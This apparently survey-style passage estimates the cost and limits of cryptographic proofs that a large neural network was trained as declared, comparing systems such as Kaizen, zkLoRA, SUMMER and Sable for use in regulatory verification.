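*zkDL* (2023) reported proofs of single training steps in under a second each, for a network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64 examples. Kaizen, published the following year, proves each step with sum-check and then proves that this proof and all earlier ones are valid, so a single proof covers the whole run and does not grow with the number of steps. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* reports that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step of the image network VGG-11 with a batch of 16 images. Liang and colleagues quote about 18 minutes, including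 the commitments. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) applied the same idea to recurrent networks, which read a text one position at a time and reuse the same weights at each position.

The largest models appear in work on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a few thin matrices alongside them. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single LoRA steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters on one A100 graphics card. Each step used only one training sample, and the proofs of successive steps are separate.

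| System | Model | Parameters | Time per step | Size | Verification | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 | 10 million | 22 min | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 0.10 s | Polynomial commitments that can be merged |
| zkLoRA (2025) | OPT-13B | 13 billion, mostly frozen | 249 s to prove, 554 s to commit | 233 MB of commitments per step | 3.7 s | Elliptic curves |
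| SUMMER (2025) | Character-level recurrent network | 12 million | 70 s | 165 KB for the whole run | 0.02 s | Hash trees |

Ray and El Jazmi (2025), in *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation*, also chose hashes. They used a STARK to prove back-propagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, and designed the system to withstand quantum computers. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that not all machine-learning applications need quantum resistance yet.

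Proofs of inference have reached much larger models. *Sable*, which is hash-based, proves 4,096 tokens of the language model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Training is harder to prove because it adds a backward pass and a weight update, and each step depends on the one before.

### An illustrative run

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 2^30 parameters, in 24 layers that are each 2,048 units wide. Each step processes 2^20 tokens, and the run has 100,000 steps. These numbers are invented for illustration. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the whole run takes about 7×10^20 operations, roughly one fifteen-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A graphics card that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second would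 finish in about 470 hours.

Lattice Jolt, a zkVM, proves 10 million cycles per second. At one operation per cycle, it would take about two million years to prove this run. A zkVM proves every multiplication as a separate instruction, while a purpose-built system can prove a whole matrix product at once.

### Sum-check for matrix products

In the example run, a typical product multiplies a table of activations, with one row for each of the 2^20 tokens, by a 2,048 × 2,048 table of weights. This takes 4.4 trillion multiplications, but the two tables and their product have only 4.3 billion entries. Sum-check makes the prover's work depend on the number of entries rather than the number of multiplications, as it did for the matrices in the discussion of Hachi.

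For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 for the rows and 2 for the columns. Evaluating the multilinear polynomials at these numbers combines the rows with weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, and the columns with weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2.

- The mixed row of A is −2·(1, 2) + 3·(3, 4) = (7, 8).
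- The mixed column of B is −1·(5, 7) + 2·(6, 8) = (7, 9).
- Their dot product is 7·7 + 8·9 = 121.
- Mixing the rows and columns of C also gives 121.

If the prover had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last value would be 127, and the check would fail.

The verifier has not seen the mixed vectors, so the prover uses sum-check to prove their dot product. The vector (7, 8) holds the values of 7 + x at 0 and 1, and (7, 9) holds those of 7 + 2x. The prover sends

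(7 + x)(7 + 2x) = 49 + 21x + 2x².

The polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 49 and 72, which add up to 121. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, where the polynomial equals 204. The verifier must then check that Ã(3, 5) = 12 and B̃(5, 2) = 17, since 12·17 = 204. It can do this with the polynomial commitment, because both are single values of committed polynomials.

The prover never commits to the individual products inside the matrix multiplication. *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose proving time for M operations on n × n matrices grows only with M·n², the number of entries.

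Training uses each table several times. If Y = X·W is a product in the forward pass and G is the gradient with respect to Y, then the backward pass computes G·Wᵀ and Xᵀ·G, the gradients for X and W. Transposing a table only swaps two groups of variables in its polynomial, so the prover can use the same commitments to X, W and G for all three products. The prover can also skip committing to a table computed by exact additions and multiplications, because sum-check turns a claim about the result into claims about the inputs. This reduction doesn't apply directly to rounding or functions such as softmax, so the prover usually has to commit to their inputs and outputs.

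### The cost of committing

One plausible count for the forward pass is 17 values for each token and each unit of a layer's width:

| Stored values | Number per unit |
| --- | --- |
| Normalised inputs to attention and to the feed-forward part | 2 |
| Queries, keys and values | 3 |
| Attention output, before and after its projection | 2 |
| Sum of the attention output and the layer's input | 1 |
| Feed-forward part, four times as wide, before and after its nonlinear function | 8 |
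| Feed-forward output | 1 |

A training step then has 17 · 24 · 2,048 · 2^20 = 816 · 2^30 values, about one for every 7,700 operations. At Greyhound's speed of 132 seconds per 2^30 values, committing to them takes 30 core-hours per step and three million core-hours for the run. Ten thousand cores would need about 12 days.

The saving grows with the width of the model, because the number of operations in a layer grows with the square of the width, while the number of stored values grows only in proportion to the width. By the same count, committing would take about 560,000 core-years for a run at the EU's threshold with layers 16,384 units wide, as in Llama 3.1 405B. That is still far too much for ordinary processors, but committing to one value per operation would take nearly 40 billion core-years.

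These estimates are optimistic. The backward pass produces a gradient for most of the stored values, which could nearly double the count. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so with 16 attention heads and sequences of 2,048 tokens, the scores before and after softmax would add about 16 values per unit. The weights, their gradients and the optimiser's two running averages add comparatively little, at 4·2^30 values per step. Every rounded number also needs extra values to prove that the rounding is correct.

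In *Sable*, the prover commits to about 6×10^11 values for the forward pass alone of Qwen2.5-32B on one sequence of 16,384 tokens. The model has 64 layers with a width of 5,120, so that is about 112 values per unit and token. Attention accounts for about half of the work at that length. If it also accounts for half of the values, the rest of the model accounts for about 56 per unit and token, more than three times the 17 assumed here.

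The estimate of three million core-hours also excludes the sum-checks, the lookups and the evaluation proofs. *Sable*'s timings include them, so they give a rough cross-check. Scaled by layer units and tokens, those timings imply that proving the forward pass would take about one hour on one graphics card for each step of the example run. If proving the backward pass takes twice as long, the whole run would need about 300,000 GPU-hours, about 600 times as many as the training took. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for a lattice commitment on this kind of workload, so the evidence is better for hash-based provers.

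### Joining 100,000 steps

If the developer made one commitment for the whole run, verification would take about seven hours on one core, by Greyhound's square-root rule. But the developer would have to keep every value until the end, which at four bytes each would take 3.5 TB per step and 350 PB in total. In practice, the developer would prove each step and then delete its intermediate values.

That leaves 100,000 proofs of about 53 KB each, or 5.3 GB in total. Checking one takes around 80 seconds, so checking them all would take about 2,200 core-hours. The regulator must also check that the weights at the end of each step match those at the start of the next.

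Kaizen and SUMMER avoid the accumulation by recursion. Lattice folding schemes can also join the steps, by merging many claims about committed vectors into one random combination. Recursion with Greyhound looks unattractive because each proof would have to cover a verifier that processes billions of random signs. A hash-based verifier mostly computes hashes. *Sable*'s verifier computes 4.2 million of them for a 4,096-token proof, and at 2.8 microseconds each, proving them all would take about 12 seconds. Its developer has built the component that proves these hashes, but not the complete recursive proof.

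### Small values

For 2^30 coefficients, Greyhound splits each 32-bit number into eight digits. An 8-bit activation needs only two digits, so a version adapted to small values could do most of the committing work with about a quarter of the computation. The prover would still need range checks to show that the values fit into 8 bits, because Greyhound's extractor may recover any number modulo q.

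Weights need more precision during training than afterwards. If 8 bits cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and an update of 0.0001 rounds to zero. But the weights make up such a small part of the committed values that using 32 bits for each weight adds little to the work of committing.

Sums over a batch are a bigger problem. The gradient for one weight is a sum of one product per token, and a product of two signed 8-bit numbers can be as large as 2^14. Over 2^20 tokens the sum can reach 2^34, which would wrap around a modulus near 2^32, and a developer could exploit that. To prevent this, the prover can divide the batch into 16 parts, whose sums stay within 2^30, and add the parts up at higher precision. This adds about 16·2^30 values per step, or 2%.

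### Adding commitments across updates

Because A·s is linear, the commitment to the new weights can be computed from the commitments to the old weights and to the update. With the toy matrix (5, 17, 42, 60) modulo 97, the weights (2, −1, 1, 0) have the commitment 35, and the update (1, 0, −1, 1) has the commitment 23. Subtracting the update gives the new weights (1, −1, 2, −1), whose commitment is 12, which is 35 − 23. The regulator can do this subtraction of commitments itself, without a proof.

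Addition also works for numbers split into digits, as long as the digits may temporarily leave their normal range. In base 10, with the lowest digit first, 47 is (7, 4) and 25 is (5, 2). Their sum (12, 6) still stands for 72, although 12 is not a proper digit. Each addition can make the entries larger, and after too many additions the commitment no longer binds the developer. The developer then has to commit to proper digits, here (2, 7), and prove that both vectors stand for the same number.

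Commitments must be larger to allow more additions. If 100 updates make a vector 100 times as long, the height of Greyhound's outer commitment rises from 7 to 13, according to the estimate used earlier.

Additivity saves little computation here, because subtracting the update takes only 2^30 of the 7×10^15 operations in a step. The prover still has to show that the update follows from the gradients, which requires lookups for common optimisers because they divide by the square root of a running average. Additivity is more useful when many machines share a batch. Each machine can commit to its own part of the gradient, and the sum of these commitments is a commitment to the total. Elliptic-curve commitments can also be added this way, without any limit on length, but ordinary hash trees cannot.

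### Proving only some steps

A developer could commit to the model's state at every step and then prove only the steps the regulator selects at random. Committing to the weights and the optimiser's two averages would take about 11,000 core-hours over the run. Committing to all the intermediate values for 1,000 selected steps would take another 30,000. The total is about one seventieth of the three million core-hours for the full run.

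If a developer cheats in 500 steps, the chance that a 1% sample misses all of them is about 0.7%. If the developer cheats in only one step, the sample misses it 99% of the time, and one step is enough to replace the weights with those of another model.

Additive commitments could limit this attack. The developer would commit to each update using only the lowest digits and prove for every step, selected or not, that these digits are small. The regulator would compute the next commitment to the weights by subtraction. An unchecked step could then move each weight only slightly. Nobody appears to have built such a system, and many small dishonest updates could still add up.

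In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) replay randomly chosen training steps instead of using succinct proofs, which they consider too slow. At each step during training, their software records hashes of the data, the optimiser's state and a projection of the weights onto a few fixed directions. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The fast version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machines. That assumption may be acceptable for a research leaderboard, but it is a weak basis for a treaty.

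### Floating-point rounding

The estimates so far assume exact integer arithmetic, but real training rounds its results, which undermines the main saving from sum-check. If the hardware rounds after every addition, a matrix product is no longer a plain sum, and the prover has to account for each rounded partial result. The example run has about 3.4×10^20 of them. Committing to one value for each would take about 1.3 million core-years, compared with about 340 for the stored values alone.

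This is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to check only a random sample of entries. Their method also requires the developer to reproduce, bit for bit, any step the regulator asks about. They put the overhead of making training deterministic at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight graphics cards. When several cards share a layer, the existing deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and they propose new software to avoid this loss.

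Another possibility is to change the computation instead of the proof. *Sable* replaces the model with an exactly specified integer version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version has the same most likely next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is 8.3% higher. With newer models, the integer versions score within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks. These results are for inference with finished models, so they don't show whether a model would train equally well with such integer arithmetic for 100,000 steps.

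Cryptographers have also begun to design proofs that tolerate small errors. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) generalised sum-check to claims that a sum is approximately equal to some value. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this to whole circuits. When the verifier tolerates small errors, a false claim passes if a polynomial is merely close to zero at a random point, and a cheating prover can shrink its error a little in every round. Das and colleagues use random points on the complex unit circle, where they can bound this shrinkage, and set the tolerances by working backwards from the final check.

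Their zero-knowledge version is not succinct, because its messages grow almost in proportion to the secret data. Tolerances are also risky over a long run. If each step may be wrong by one part in 2^24, a developer could push a weight in the same direction at every step and move it by 0.6% over 100,000 steps.

### Keeping the weights secret

Commercial developers will want proofs that hide their weights and data. Among the lattice systems, Jindo hides them by design, while LaBRADOR and Greyhound need additional masking to do so. Lattice Jolt does not hide them yet.

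Hash-based systems are more developed for large models. *Sable* is not zero-knowledge, and its developer calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a model's secret weights. The same paper describes FlashProve, a hash-based system from Anthropic that proves inference and hides the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model, with proofs of about 18.8 MB. One set of hiding commitments in FlashProve can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design, also for inference, that removes this limit by masking everything that depends on the weights with fresh random values in each proof.

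Short proofs offer some protection even without masking, because a proof cannot reveal more information than it contains. The example's weights take up about 1 GB at 8 bits each, so a single 53 KB proof could reveal at most one part in 20,000 of them. This limit gives no protection across 100,000 separate proofs, which together are five times the size of the weights. Short proofs also do not protect small secrets. With an unmasked commitment, anyone who guesses the exact dataset can compute its commitment and confirm the guess.

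Zero knowledge does not normally hide the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the method is often a trade secret, yet the public verification procedure essentially contains it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the architecture in a private, committed specification. Cong and colleagues hide the method by proving that a valid proof exists without showing that proof. The regulator then needs separate assurance that the hidden program is a training program of the declared kind.

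### Does a regulator need a 50 KB proof?

For a single proof, hardly. Even *Sable*'s 135 MiB would take about 11 seconds to send over a 100-megabit connection.

Proof size matters when there are many proofs or many recipients. With one proof per step, the example run would produce about 6 GB of lattice proofs at 60 KB each, or 28 GB of hash-based proofs at 276 KB each. Either set would fit on a laptop. Commitments as large as those of Liao and colleagues, at 136 to 233 MB per step, would total 14 to 23 TB. Small proofs would also help if developers had to post them on a public ledger, or if every answer from a model came with one.

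Resistance to quantum computers probably matters more, though less for the proof than for the commitments. A curve-based proof made today would still be convincing in 2040 if it had a reliable timestamp. But if an auditor may ask new questions about the dataset then, a developer with a quantum computer could open a curve-based commitment to data it never used. Lattice and hash-based commitments should both prevent this, so quantum resistance is a reason to avoid elliptic curves but not to choose lattices over hashes.

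### What no proof of training shows

None of these proofs can rule out an undeclared run. To rule one out, a regulator would need to know which chips the developer controls and how it used them.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, in which a developer could fabricate consistent commitments for a computation that never took place on the declared cluster. They propose devices that record hashes of the traffic between the cluster's machines, but these would not capture traffic inside a machine. The proposal also leaves out training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

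The proof also does not cover human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain that classical interactive proofs require the computation to be fully defined mathematically, which excludes steps that consult a person or the web. They construct proofs for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers from such sources are wrong, so the verifier can check just a few answers. Training on human ratings may not tolerate wrong answers in this way. A developer can commit to the ratings and prove that it trained on them, but the proof does not show that a person gave them.
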